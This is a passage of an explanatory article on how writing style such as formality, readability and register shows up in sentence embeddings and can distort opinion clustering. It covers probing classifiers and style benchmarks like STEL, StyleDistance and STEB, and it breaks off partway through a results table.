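# How writing style affects sentence embeddings, and how to test and correct opinion groupings built on them

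## What a sentence embedding is and how style gets into it

A sentence embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers, called a vector, that a computer model calculates for a sentence or short text. Developers train general-purpose models, called semantic embedding models, to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. Search engines use the vectors to find passages that answer a query, and researchers use them to sort thousands of survey answers or public comments into groups without reading each one. The vectors also reflect writing style, including formality, dialect and punctuation habits. If style affects the vectors enough to change which comments are grouped together, the groups become a less reliable guide to what people think.

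Suppose a town proposes to close its high street to cars on Saturdays, and four residents send in comments.

| | Formal | Informal |
|---|---|---|
| For | "I support closing the high street to cars on Saturdays, as it would make shopping there safer and more pleasant." | "yeah close the high street to cars on saturdays, it'd be way safer n nicer to shop" |
| Against | "I oppose closing the high street to cars on Saturdays, as it would deprive the shops of customers who drive." | "nah don't close the high street to cars on saturdays, shops'll lose everyone who drives" |

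All four comments are about the same topic. The rows differ in stance, the writer's position on that topic. The columns differ in register, the variety of language that suits a situation, such as a letter to the council or a message to a friend. Topic and stance are part of meaning (what the writer says), while register is part of style (how the writer says it).

A council officer who is counting opinions wants the comments grouped by opinion (the rows). Plain word-matching would group them by style (the columns), because the two formal comments share twelve distinct words although their writers disagree, while the two comments in favour share only eight. An embedding model should do better, and how much better depends on how it turns the text into a vector.

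### From a comment to a vector

The model first cuts the comment into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. "Street" is usually a single token, while "shops'll" breaks into several. Some models also turn everything into lower case at this step, which makes "Saturdays" and "saturdays" identical. Each token then gets a starting vector from a table that the model learned in training.

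These vectors pass through a stack of transformer layers. Each layer recalculates every token's vector by mixing in information from other tokens in the text, so "close" gets a different vector after "don't" than after "yeah". The last layer produces one vector per token, and pooling combines these into a single vector for the whole comment. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, tried three ways of pooling: taking the output for a marker at the start of the text, averaging all the token vectors, and taking the largest value at each position across the token vectors. They made averaging the default. Other models use the last token's vector instead. The length of the final vector also varies by model. OpenAI's *Text and Code Embeddings by Contrastive Pre-Training* (2022) describes models that produce between 1,024 and 12,288 numbers per text.

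Averaging gives "yeah", "way" and "n" the same weight as "cars". Whether that matters depends on what the layers leave in those tokens' vectors, and they seem to reduce style without removing it. In *From Semantics to Style*, Yamauchi and Aizawa (2026) trained a small add-on for each layer of an embedding model and compared the results. The last layer did best on most tests of meaning but worst on a dataset of toxic sentences and their polite rewrites. On that dataset, a sentence came out closer to one that matched it in tone than to one that matched it in content in 83% of cases with the add-on on the last layer, compared with 92% on a middle layer. Even 83% means a lot of style survives. But the add-on had learned to look for style, so these figures measure what a trained tool can recover and don't show how the unmodified vectors are arranged.

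### From vectors to groups

The usual score for the closeness of two vectors **a** and **b** is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(\mathbf a,\mathbf b)=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

The similarity score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. One way to see how style affects the score is to treat an embedding as a sum of parts, as *The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Sachan and colleagues, 2025) does. One part represents the content of interest. The others represent confounders, which are properties such as source or author that also affect the score. Multiplying two such sums produces a term that compares content with content, which the analyst wants, but also terms that compare confounders with confounders and content with confounders.

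An example with three invented numbers per comment shows how the strength of style can decide whether comments group by opinion or by style. The first number is 3 for all four comments and represents their shared topic. The second is +1 for comments in favour and −1 for those against. The third is +*s* for formal comments and −*s* for informal ones, so *s* is the strength of style. The two comments in favour then have a cosine similarity of (10 − *s*²)/(10 + *s*²), and the two formal comments have one of (8 + *s*²)/(10 + *s*²). If *s* is 0.5, these similarities are 0.95 and 0.80, so the officer gets groups that share an opinion (the rows). If *s* is 2, they are 0.43 and 0.86, so the officer gets groups that share a style (the columns). In both cases, a classifier could tell formal from informal perfectly by the sign of the third number, so style can be detectable in an embedding without having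 much effect on its distances.

The same arithmetic applies to real embeddings, although they represent topic, stance and style as directions in the vector space rather than in separate coordinates. It also explains why style can seem to have little effect in a collection of texts on mixed topics. In *A Survey on Representing Linguistic Style*, Wegmann, Aggazzotti and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 500 sentences in the style of Wikipedia and plotted the originals and rewrites together. The two sets overlapped with the semantic model all-mpnet-base-v2 but separated with a style embedding model, which places texts with similar writing style close together. However, the sentences cover many subjects, and differences in topic can outweigh all others. Comments on a single proposal share a topic, so the differences between their embeddings are much smaller, and both stance and style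 contribute to them.

Stance may have only a weak influence on an embedding. Yamauchi and Aizawa's add-ons reached a correlation of 0.89 with human ratings on a standard test of sentence similarity, but only 0.72 and 0.65 on two datasets of arguments about social issues. Those datasets measure how similar two arguments are, which is a little different from whether their writers are on the same side, but they are closer to the officer's task than the standard test is.

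Analysts often use k-means to form groups. The analyst picks a number of groups, *k*, and the program starts with *k* provisional centres. It assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. When all the vectors have the same length, a smaller distance always means a higher cosine similarity, so whatever affects cosine similarity also affects the groups. In the invented example, the best split into two groups follows stance when *s* is below 1 and register when *s* is above 1.

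Topic-modelling pipelines add steps before and after the grouping. By default, BERTopic, a popular open-source package, embeds the texts, reduces the vectors to a few dimensions, and finds dense groups among them with a method that does not need the number of groups in advance. It then lists the words that are unusually frequent in each group. Because these words are picked after the groups are formed, a group that formed around register can still get a plausible topical label.

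Something similar happens with real data. When Fan and colleagues ran k-means with 25 groups on a mixture of US senators' tweets and summaries of congressional bills, some groups came almost entirely from one source. Tweets and bill summaries also differ in purpose and length, so we can't attribute the split to style alone.

### Why training leaves style in

An embedding model learns what counts as similar from pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer. In contrastive training, the standard method, a program adjusts the model until the members of a pair lie closer to each other than to unrelated texts. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Text Embeddings by Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Pre-training*, the paper behind the E5 models, use the most common loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. For a text *q*, its partner *p* and unrelated texts *n*₁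 to *n*ₘ, it is

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s(q,p)}}{e^{s(q,p)}+\sum_{j=1}^{m}e^{s(q,n_j)}}$$

where *s*(·,·) is now a similarity score, usually the cosine times a constant. The loss approaches zero when the partner scores far above everything else. The unrelated texts come cheaply, since developers can use the other texts in the same training batch. Merrick (2024), in *Embedding And Clustering Your Data Can Improve Contrastive Pretraining*, rearranges the formula to show that, with a large constant, the loss is roughly the highest similarity in the batch minus the partner's own. Only texts that the model might confuse with the true partner contribute much to training.

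With that formula, the model learns whatever separates partners from non-partners in the data, whether or not it is meaning. E5 and OpenAI's models also began as language models already trained to predict words, and style helps with that task. For example, in "it'd be way safer ___ nicer to shop", a model that represents the sentence's informality can assign "n" a reasonable probability, while one that represents only the meaning will always predict "and". Wegmann and colleagues give this as the reason semantic models are often sensitive to style. Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti (2026) found in *STEB* that language models trained only to fill in masked words beat every semantic embedding model on style tasks, which fits that explanation.

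The contrastive stage could in principle remove style, but mixing sources within a batch works against that. Training data come from sources as varied as forums, encyclopedias and scientific papers. In a mixed batch, the model can reject most wrong partners by style alone, because the answer to a chatty forum question seldom reads like a journal abstract. To block this shortcut, *Nomic Embed* (Nussbaum et al., 2024) fills each batch from one source. *Ruri* (2024), a paper on Japanese embedding models, does the same and credits the practice to two earlier models, GTE and InstructOR. Merrick cites evidence that single-source batches make models more accurate, but does not settle why. The gain may come simply from harder comparisons.

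Fan and colleagues point out that single-source batches can have the side effect of placing texts from different sources in different regions of the vector space. To see how the loss formula allows this, suppose every text from one forum has the same extra component in its vector, at right angles to everything else. Within a batch from that forum, the component raises every dot product by the same amount, so it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor and cancels out. Because the loss does not change, training does not push the model to remove the component. With cosine similarity the cancellation is only partial, because a large shared component also brings the scores closer together. Sources differ in more than style, but texts from one forum tend to share a register, so Fan and colleagues' point about sources applies at least partly to style.

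A model could learn to ignore register from many pairs like the two comments in favour, with the two formal comments as a contrasting non-pair. Ordinary collections contain few of either. People who answer a question on a forum tend to write in the forum's style, and Fan and colleagues note that partners from different sources are scarce. Even a supply of matched pairs does not guarantee success. The multilingual E5 models were trained on translations, which match in meaning by design, alongside a great deal of text in single languages. Yet when Fan and colleagues took German and French summaries of the same Swiss court cases, the direction in which the E5 vectors varied most separated the two languages almost exactly. This is an extreme case, because language is a far bigger difference than register. Yamauchi and Aizawa give a milder example of two sentence pairs, in which new vocabulary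 lowered the similarity score more than a new subject did, although a human reader would see the new subject as the change of meaning. This is a single illustration, but the comments on the high street are similar, because one word separates "I support closing" from "I oppose closing", while a change of register alters nearly all the words around it.

### Where style ends and meaning begins

So far style and meaning have looked like two separate things. Scholars disagree about whether they are.

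The older view separates how something is said from what is said. Wegmann and Nguyen (2021), in *Does It Capture STEL?*, build a test of style measures on this distinction. For what is said, sociolinguists treat two wordings as having the same referential meaning if they are true in exactly the same situations. Style and content can be defined separately, but in practice they are still correlated. Wegmann and Nguyen note that people speak more formally in a job interview than in a bar, and also talk more about their jobs. Style can also correlate with opinion. If shopkeepers object to the street closure in careful letters and teenagers support it in text-message prose, a grouping by register will look very much like a grouping by stance.

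Much computational work uses the word "style" differently. In research on style transfer, where a program rewrites a text to change one attribute and keep the rest, style often means whatever varies consistently within or between datasets. Jin et al. (2022), in *Deep Learning for Text Style Transfer*, therefore use "style" and "attribute" interchangeably, and their attributes can include sentiment and even topic. This definition is convenient for an engineer who wants to make one set of texts read like another, but dangerous for the council officer. Supporting and opposing comments also differ consistently, so a tool that removed "style" in this sense could remove the opinion.

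Others doubt that style can be cleanly separated from meaning. Wegmann and colleagues collect the arguments in their survey. Some sociolinguists hold that only differences in pronunciation leave meaning unchanged, and that any change in wording or grammar alters it. Penelope Eckert argues that a style connects what someone says to the social world and so has a social meaning of its own. The informal comment in favour supports these doubts, because "way safer" is a stronger claim than "safer". It is hard to write two comments that differ only in register.

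The survey offers a workable compromise, on which *STEB* also draws. It defines a style as distinctive patterns in the language of a person, group, register or other object of study, at any level from spelling to the organisation of a whole text. These patterns "should not chiefly measure, but can correlate with, semantic meaning". *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) explains that some linguists use the word only for an individual's habits, or separate it from register, which follows the situation, and genre, which follows the format. Wegmann and colleagues deliberately keep the definition broad and include register and dialect, partly because linguists do not draw these lines consistently. The broad definition suits the sorting of opinions, since any of these patterns could move the embeddings of two comments further apart even when the comments express similar opinions.

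The compromise works less well for hedging. Linguists count words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" among the features of a style, and some people hedge out of habit or politeness. But a resident who writes "perhaps it might help a little" may also support the closure less than one who writes "close it". Anger raises the same difficulty. Yamauchi and Aizawa observe that style-transfer researchers often treat emotional tone as style, even though it can change what a sentence means. For each of their datasets, they also averaged the differences between an embedding model's vectors for contrasting sentences, then grouped the averages by similarity. The differences of meaning joined first, then style, and sentiment last, so in that model anger is not simply a kind of informality.

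Whether an angry objection and a mild one belong in the same group depends on what the council wants to know. If it wants a count for and against, they belong together. If it wants to know how strongly people feel, a method that filters out anger as style would discard data the council needs.

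## Reading formality and readability from an embedding with a classifier

A council officer who suspects that register affects the comments' embeddings can first check whether the embeddings contain information about register. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text from its embedding alone. If a probe can distinguish formal from informal comments it wasn't trained on, the embeddings contain information about formality or about something correlated with it. Much of the work in probing goes into determining which of the two the probe has detected.

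### The procedure

The work starts with labels. For formality, several people could read each comment and mark it formal or informal. Dropping the comments on which they disagree gives cleaner labels but an easier test, because the borderline cases disappear. For readability, a formula can do the labelling. The Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which expresses difficulty as a US school grade, needs only counts of words, sentences and syllables. Ehara (2026), in *Flesch-Kincaid Readability Depends Only on the Topic Distribution in Long Texts*, gives it as

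$$\text{grade}=0.39\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}}+11.8\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}-15.59$$

Each of the two formal comments on the high street is one sentence of 20 words and 27 syllables, which puts it at grade 8.1. The informal comments are at grades 6.3 (for) and 6.0 (against).

The officer then balances the classes. If 80 of 100 comments are formal, a classifier that labels every comment "formal" is 80% accurate without distinguishing formal from informal text. With equal numbers of each, it would be only 50% accurate. For a continuous score such as a grade level, the officer first divides the scores into bands. If each band holds the same number of texts, the classes are already balanced.

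Next, the embedding model turns each text into a vector. The model and the vectors then stay frozen, because training the model further on formality labels would put formality into the vectors, and the officer wants to know whether it is already there.

The standard probe is logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the embedding **x** by a weight, adds the results and a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability:

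$$p(\text{formal})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf x+b)}}$$

Training adjusts only the weights **w** and the constant. The weights define a direction in the vector space, and the probe classifies a comment by how far its vector lies along that direction. In the invented example with three numbers per comment, training would put nearly all the weight on the third number.

Accuracy on held-out texts, which the probe did not train on, is the score that counts. If forty residents send in the same campaign letter and copies end up in both the training and held-out sets, the probe can score well by matching copies.

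Finally, the officer compares the accuracy with chance and with the accuracy of simpler classifiers, such as one that gets only the number of words in each comment, or one that gets how often each word appears. If length alone gives 75% and the embedding gives 78%, there is very little evidence that the embedding captures anything about formality beyond length.

### Choosing the probe and its controls

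A linear probe finds only properties that vary along a straight direction. A small neural network can also find properties that follow more complicated patterns, so it will miss fewer. But a powerful classifier may learn the property itself from the labels, using other information in the vectors, and its accuracy then reflects the classifier as much as the embedding. Linear probes can do this too. A linear classifier trained on word counts soon learns from the labels that "yeah" is informal, although nothing in the counts marks it as such.

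Control tasks with random labels help show how much of a probe's score comes from something other than the property being tested. If the officer gives each comment a random label, a sound probe should score at chance on held-out comments, and a higher score suggests duplicates or a fault in the split. In a more demanding version, the officer gives each author one random label and puts comments by the same author in both the training and held-out sets. The probe can then beat chance only by recognising authors. If it scores almost as well on these labels as on the real formality labels with the same split, it may also be predicting formality by recognising authors.

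A formality probe also needs a control for topic. If residents write formally about planning law and informally about dogs in the park, the probe may predict formality by telling the two topics apart, which is easy with an embedding trained to represent meaning. *Topic Aware Probing* (2024) describes a way to check for this, in which the researcher trains the probe on one topic and compares its accuracy on held-out texts from that topic with its accuracy on the others. If the two are about the same, the probe doesn't rely much on topic. A drop on the other topics is harder to interpret, because people may also express formality differently when they write about different things. Matched texts, which say the same thing in two registers, avoid this problem, but someone has to write them.

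### From probing tasks to style directions

In 2018, Alexis Conneau and colleagues made probing a systematic way to study sentence embeddings, using a broad set of tasks that each test for one linguistic property. *Writing Style Author Embedding Evaluation* (Terreau, Gourru and Velcin, 2021) applied the idea to style in author embeddings, which are vectors that represent a writer rather than a text. Researchers usually judged these embeddings by whether they could identify who wrote a document, but a model can pass that test by recognising an author's favourite subjects.

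Terreau and colleagues instead trained regression models to predict 301 features of an author's writing from the author's vector. The features include the frequencies of punctuation marks, parts of speech and 174 function words (such as "does" and "once"), and seven indexes of complexity and readability. To check that the features describe style, they used the features alone to identify authors from among 50 candidates, and were right 88% of the time.

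Terreau and colleagues then compared two models designed for author embedding with two general sentence encoders, Sentence-BERT and Universal Sentence Encoder. For the general models, they averaged the vectors of all of an author's sentences. These averages gave better predictions on almost every group of features, although the researchers had expected them to do worse, partly because the general models weren't trained to find style. They attribute the result to pretraining on very large collections of text. This is good evidence that general-purpose embeddings contain style, but only for writers with a lot of text. In their collection of books, each author's vector is an average over 2,000 sentences. Averaging cancels much of what changes from one sentence to the next, so an author's habits stand out far more than they would in a single comment. The regression was also non-linear, so the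 features need not lie along straight directions in the embedding.

Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Representation of Lexical Stylistic Features in Language Models' Embedding Space*, scored formality without training a classifier. They took seven pairs of expressions with roughly the same meaning but different formality, such as "yeah" and "yes" or "my dad" and "father". In each pair, they subtracted the informal vector from the formal one, which cancels most of the shared meaning, and then averaged the seven differences to get a formality direction. To score a sentence, they averaged the cosine similarities between its word vectors and that direction. They used seven more pairs, such as "help" and "assist", to get a direction for complexity.

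The test was to pick the more formal, or the more complex, of two sentences with similar meanings. The best set-up was right 86.7% of the time for formality and 76.5% for complexity, compared with about 50% for guessing. A rule that treats rare words as formal was right only 41.4% of the time, perhaps because slang and misspellings are rare too. GloVe, an older method that gives a word the same vector in every context, reached 82.8% for formality but only 60.0% for complexity. Individual words seem to reveal most of a sentence's formality, while its complexity seems to depend more on how the words combine.

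The two sentences in each pair say much the same thing, so topic cannot explain these results. The match is only approximate, though, as one example pairs "that's the stupidest suggestion EVER" with "Those recommendations were unsolicited and undesirable", which is politer but also a different complaint. More importantly for the council officer, Lyu and colleagues tested word vectors inside general language models such as BERT. They did not test whether the directions remain after the further training that turns such a model into a semantic embedding model.

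### What STEB's probes recover

Rivera Soto and colleagues ran probes on semantic embedding models as part of STEB, their Style Text Embedding Benchmark. STEB has 96 datasets in seven languages, and they tested 40 models on it, including semantic and style embedding models, language models with no embedding training, and simple counts of words and other features. Probing is one of the benchmark's five tasks. The other four (clustering, pair classification, order alignment and retrieval) depend on how close the vectors are to each other.

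The probing texts are Amazon reviews, blog posts, Reddit comments and Stack Exchange posts, about 9,000 to 39,000 of each. A program calculates 46 surface features for every text. Twelve concern words, syllables, characters and punctuation, and the other 34 count parts of speech, such as the number of nouns and the number of different nouns. Each feature's values are divided into five bins with roughly equal numbers of texts, so guessing is right about 20% of the time. A separate probe predicts the bin for each feature, and the final score is the average accuracy across features. The paper describes the probe as logistic regression in one place and as a small neural network in another, so the scores may not measure only linear information.

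| Representation | Type | Probing accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | language model trained to fill in masked words | 61.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | language model trained to fill in masked words | 57.9 |
| StyleDistance | style embedding model | 57.9 |
| TF-IDF n-grams | weighted counts | 55.7 |
| Stylometric features | surface and part-of-speech features | 53.3 |
| E5-base-v2 | semantic embedding model | 52.1 |
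| E5-large-v2 | semantic embedding model | 49.0 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | semantic embedding model | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | semantic embedding model | 43.0 |
| Function words | counts | 38.0 |
| Guessing | | about 20 |

All nine semantic embedding models score more than twice as high as guessing, so a good deal of surface form is still recoverable after training for meaning. They all score below the TF-IDF baseline, which counts short sequences of characters, words and part-of-speech tags and gives more weight to the rarer ones. The baseline doesn't represent meaning, but it works directly from the surface of the text. An embedding has to compress the whole text into a fixed number of values and is trained to keep meaning. The comparison suggests that a semantic embedding keeps less surface detail than the baseline, or keeps it in a form that the probe cannot use. Style could still distort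 opinion groupings, because a model could lose most of this detail and still place all the informal comments close together.

The practical ceiling for these probes is probably far below 100%, which would put a score of 50% more than halfway to the best achievable result. The stylometric baseline reached only 53.3%, even though it consists of surface and part-of-speech features from the same software that produced the labels.

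Some of the gap between RoBERTa-base and the semantic models probably comes from embedding training, though the models also differ in other ways. LUAR-MUD, a style embedding model trained to recognise authors, scored only 53.0%, and Rivera Soto and colleagues suggest that such specialised training can also reduce sensitivity to linguistic features. The low score of Qwen3-Embedding-8B may instead come from the kind of language model it started as, since five Qwen language models with no embedding training scored between 41.8% and 43.3%. Its score isn't good evidence that Qwen's developers found a way to remove style.

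A bigger problem is that most of the 46 features are totals. A long review contains more nouns, syllables and punctuation marks than a short one, so a probe that recovered only the length of the text would score above 20% on most of the features. STEB's probing score may therefore depend largely on how well an embedding preserves length. The 46 features also do not include formality or grade level.

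### Why grade level is hard to probe

Direct probes of formality or Flesch-Kincaid grade seem to be rare for the embedding models of 2025 and 2026. The grade is also an awkward label for short opinions. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) explains that readability formulas use word length as a rough measure of word complexity and sentence length as a rough measure of grammatical complexity. The formulas were designed for whole passages, although they also work on single sentences.

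When a text is a single sentence, its number of words per sentence is its length. The two comments against the closure differ by about 2.1 grades, and 1.95 of that comes from the formal comment's five extra words. A probe that predicted grade level for comments like these would mostly be predicting length.

Punctuation also distorts the grade. Replacing the comma in the informal comment in favour with a full stop would lower its grade from 6.3 to 3.0, even though the words stay the same. A comment of 60 ordinary words with no full stop gets a grade of about 23, well into postgraduate study. For informal writing, the formula can rank texts in nearly the opposite order to the one a reader would choose.

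Longer texts even out these accidents but not the influence of topic. Ehara split documents in half, estimated the mix of topics in one half from its content words, and used that to predict the grade of the other half. The predictions correlated with the actual grades at 0.78 in the Brown corpus, a standard collection of American English, and at 0.88 in the written part of the British National Corpus. Ehara warns that a topic mix estimated this way also reflects genre, register and style, so the correlations don't measure the effect of subject matter alone.

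Some subjects come with longer words, so a text's topic can help predict its grade level. In a 20-word comment, writing "pedestrianisation" instead of a two-syllable word such as "closing" adds five syllables and raises the grade level by almost three. In the Brown corpus, topic added almost nothing to the prediction once Ehara had accounted for genre and the average number of syllables in content words. Since a semantic embedding represents topic well, a probe could use topic to predict grade level quite accurately, even if the embedding contained no other information about reading difficulty.

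The same confusion can affect tests for formality, since formal comments are often longer and may deal with different matters. One remedy is to pick formal and informal comments of equal length on the same proposal. If there are too few of those, the officer can report how well a classifier predicts formality from length and topic labels alone, and count only the improvement that the embedding adds.

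### Detectable but weak

Even a probe that passes all these checks can detect a register difference too small to affect the groups, as in the example with three numbers per comment when *s* was 0.5. The probe's accuracy depends on the gap between the classes relative to the spread within each class, whereas cosine similarity depends on the absolute size of the gap.

Some invented figures show how far apart these can be. For vectors **a** and **b** of length 1,

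$$\cos(\mathbf a,\mathbf b)=1-\tfrac12\lVert\mathbf a-\mathbf b\rVert^2$$

Suppose that formal and informal comments lie 0.1 apart, on average, along the probe's direction, and that each class is normally distributed along it with a standard deviation of 0.02. A boundary halfway between the classes is then 2.5 standard deviations from the centre of each, so the probe is right about 99% of the time. But a difference of 0.1 along one direction lowers the cosine similarity by only 0.1²/2, or 0.005. If comments with opposite opinions typically differ by 0.1 in cosine similarity, formality hardly matters. If they differ by only 0.01, formality could change some of the groups, even though the probe's accuracy is the same.

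*Embedding Style Beyond Topics* (Icard, Zve and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of how readability relates to the position of embeddings in practice. Icard and colleagues used Terreau and colleagues' features with 12 embedding models. They took 73 versions of the same story, each written by Raymond Queneau in a different style, and had GPT-4o rewrite them all in a single style. They then compared texts from the two sets. Differences in the readability and complexity indexes correlated with differences in how far the texts lay from the centre of their set, at 0.36 in French and 0.18 in English. However, they measured these distances after reducing the embeddings to two dimensions, which can distort them.

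In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the full embeddings of 500 pairs of chatbot answers, using three recent embedding models. The two answers in each pair responded to the same question. Similarity in readability correlated with embedding similarity at only 0.20 to 0.25, compared with 0.47 to 0.64 for two measures of shared wording. Even these low correlations may overstate the influence of readability, since answers that make the same points probably tend to be about equally hard to read.

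The correlation between similarity in length and embedding similarity ranged from −0.11 to 0.08, depending on the model. It was 0.08 for Qwen3-Embedding-8B, yet STEB's probes scored twice the chance level on that model for features that mostly rise with length. The two studies used different texts, and chatbot answers are not public opinions. Still, the most likely explanation is that this model's vectors contain a fair amount of information about length, in directions that barely affect cosine similarity.

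## Tests that set style against meaning

A probe can pick up information that barely affects cosine similarity. To see what does affect it, researchers compare matched texts whose style and meaning they chose in advance. Wegmann and Nguyen built such a test, STEL (style evaluation framework), in 2021. A 2022 version sets style directly against meaning.

### Matching sentences by style alone

A STEL item consists of two pairs of sentences. The sentences in each pair say roughly the same thing in different styles, and the two pairs have unrelated subjects. The task is to put the second pair in the same style order as the first pair, called the anchors. In one of Wegmann and Nguyen's items, the anchors are "r u a fan of them or something?" (A1) and "Are you one of their fans?" (A2). The second pair is about a young doctor's bad haircut. S1 is the formal version ("that young physician") and S2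 is the informal one ("that young dr"). The correct answer is to swap S1 and S2, because the informal anchor comes first.

The model only supplies the vectors. A fixed rule then compares four cosine similarities and keeps the order S1, S2 if

$$(1-\cos(A_1,S_1))^2+(1-\cos(A_2,S_2))^2<(1-\cos(A_1,S_2))^2+(1-\cos(A_2,S_1))^2$$

In an invented example, the informal anchor has a similarity of 0.10 with the formal haircut sentence and 0.20 with the informal one. The formal anchor has a similarity of 0.18 with the formal sentence and 0.12 with the informal one. The left side is 0.81 + 0.77 = 1.58 and the right side is 0.64 + 0.67 = 1.31, so the rule correctly swaps the sentences.

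All four similarities are low because fans and haircuts are barely related. The two haircut sentences are also about equally far in meaning from both anchors, so a very small effect of style on the similarity can decide their order. Like a probe, STEL tests whether style is detectable, but it uses the cosine similarity itself and needs no trained classifier.

The 2021 test has 815 items on formality, 815 on complexity, 100 on contractions and 100 on numbers used as letters, as in "4ever". Wegmann and Nguyen had five people answer each candidate item on formality and complexity, and kept an item if at least three gave the expected answer. About 90% of the formality candidates passed but only 68% of the complexity candidates, so people often can't tell which of two sentences is simpler.

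Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The case-sensitive version of BERT, a language model with no embedding training, scored 77%. Three general-purpose sentence encoders scored lower: 68% for a multilingual model trained on paraphrases, 61% for all-mpnet-base-v2 and 59% for Universal Sentence Encoder. On formality alone, all-mpnet-base-v2 scored 64%, and on complexity 53%, barely better than guessing. If formality had a strong and consistent effect on this model's similarities, the model should have got nearly all the formality items right, because nothing else in the items favors either answer. The 64% score suggests that formality does affect the similarities, but less than accidental differences between sentences do.

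These scores are best compared within a single paper. RoBERTa-base, another language model without embedding training, got 61% in 2021 but 80% in the paper that introduced the next version of the test.

### Making style compete with meaning

In *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022) modified STEL to set style against meaning by replacing the formal haircut sentence with the formal anchor. The informal anchor, "r u a fan of them or something?", can now be matched with either "Are you one of their fans?", which shares its meaning, or the informal haircut sentence, which shares its style. The modified test, STEL-or-Content, counts the haircut sentence as correct.

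A score of 100% means that the sentence in the anchor's style is always closer to the anchor, 0% means that the paraphrase always is, and guessing would score 50%. RoBERTa-base scored 5%, so the paraphrase was closer 95% of the time. The same model scored 80% on STEL in the same paper, so its similarities also reflect style to a large degree.

Even models trained for style did poorly on this test. The best one in the 2022 paper was trained on Reddit posts to place two posts by the same author closer together than posts by different authors in the same conversation. It scored 42% overall, with 69% on formality, 24% on complexity and 4% on contractions. Scores can be so low because, in a contraction item, the anchor and its paraphrase may be identical except for "it's" and "it has", while the competing sentence has almost no words in common with either.

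Wegmann and colleagues warn against using this score alone, because a model could do well just by pushing texts with the same content apart. Some items may also be mislabeled, because the construction guarantees only that one sentence in each pair is more informal than the other. If both haircut sentences were very informal and the two anchors differed only slightly in formality, the paraphrase would be closer to the anchor in style as well as in meaning.

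### Forty features and synthetic pairs

The 2022 test covers only four kinds of style, partly because matched sentences are scarce. For *StyleDistance* (2024), Patel, Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4 to write matched sentences. They chose 40 features, including formal tone, active voice, long words, emojis and misspellings, and generated 100 pairs for each. One sentence in each pair has the feature, and the other is a paraphrase that lacks it or has less of it. To vary the sentences, they gave each prompt a topic drawn from web text, a length, a tense and a point of view. The pairs can serve as new items for STEL and STEL-or-Content, and *mStyleDistance* (2025) adds multilingual and cross-lingual versions of STEL-or-Content.

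Patel and colleagues also used the pairs to train a style embedding model, StyleDistance. Each training example has an anchor *a*, a text *p* with the same style but a different meaning, and a text *n* with a different style. The loss, where *f* gives a text's vector, is

$$L=\max\left(0,\ \lVert f(a)-f(p)\rVert^2-\lVert f(a)-f(n)\rVert^2+0.1\right)$$

The loss reaches zero once the squared distance from the anchor to *n* exceeds the squared distance from the anchor to *p* by 0.1. In half the examples, *n* is a paraphrase of the anchor, so each of these examples is a STEL-or-Content item used for training.

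StyleDistance averaged 29% on STEL-or-Content, compared with 22% for the 2022 style model and 5% for RoBERTa-base. This evaluation used the natural sentences from the earlier tests and added emoji use as a fifth feature. A version trained only on synthetic pairs reached 31%. When Patel and colleagues left the tested features out of its training, its average fell to 22%, and it fell to 18% when they also left out related features. The score on contractions dropped from 22% to zero. The model seems to have learned particular features more than style in general, so its results depend a good deal on which features the training pairs cover.

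The synthetic pairs were meant to keep meaning out of the style model. Earlier training data relied on authorship, and people often return to the same subjects, so a model could learn to match topics instead of style. In an example from Patel and colleagues, both posts by one author praise a Spider-Man game, while the contrasting post by someone else is on a different topic. Using paraphrases prevents this, but only if they have the same meaning.

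Some of the 40 style features can't be changed without also changing the meaning. These include positive sentiment, sarcasm, offensive language, and a focus on the future instead of the present. If a resident writes that closing the high street would be wonderful, a version without the positive sentiment loses some of the support for the proposal. A model trained on such pairs learns to treat approval as style, even though it is part of the opinion.

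Patel and colleagues acknowledge that some features blur style with content, and they checked the pairs in two ways. Graduate students judged whether each sentence had or lacked its feature, and agreed with the labels 92% of the time. That figure doesn't measure whether the meaning stayed the same. To check meaning, they used all-mpnet-base-v2, which gave the two sentences in a pair an average similarity of 0.88, the same as for natural pairs from the 2021 test. But style may also affect all-mpnet-base-v2, so the average could fall short of 1 because GPT-4 changed the meaning or because the model reacted to the change of style. An average over 40 features can also hide large changes in meaning on a few of them.

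### Order alignment in STEB

STEB, the 2026 benchmark whose probing scores appeared earlier, combines these tests with others under the name "order alignment". Its 11 datasets include the STEL items, the synthetic pairs, Shakespeare's lines with modern versions, news articles at three reading levels, and messages rewritten at five levels of formality. The model must arrange a set of texts in the same style order as a set of anchors. The harder variant adds a distractor to the set, a text that shares the anchors' topic but not their style. The score is the percentage of items the model gets completely right.

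Rivera Soto and colleagues don't give a chance level for this variant, but it follows from the number of anchors. With *n* anchors and *n* + 1 texts to choose from, there are (*n* + 1)! possible answers, so a random guess is right 1 time in 2 with one anchor (the STEL-or-Content set-up), 1 in 6 with two, 1 in 24 with three and 1 in 720 with five. Most of the datasets consist of pairs. Over the 11 datasets, guessing would average about 14% if each item uses all the available styles as anchors, and 50% if each item has a single anchor.

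The table gives two averages of the distractor scores. The headline average gives equal weight to each group of datasets on which models rank similarly, and the second comes from a separate analysis of how well models ignore content. The two differ so much for some models probably because they are weighted differently.

| Model | Type | Distractor items, headline average (%) | Distractor items, second average (%) | Clustering (V-measure × 100) | Pair classification (AUROC × 100) |
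|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | semantic | 14.6 | 5.1 | 8.5 | 60.4 |
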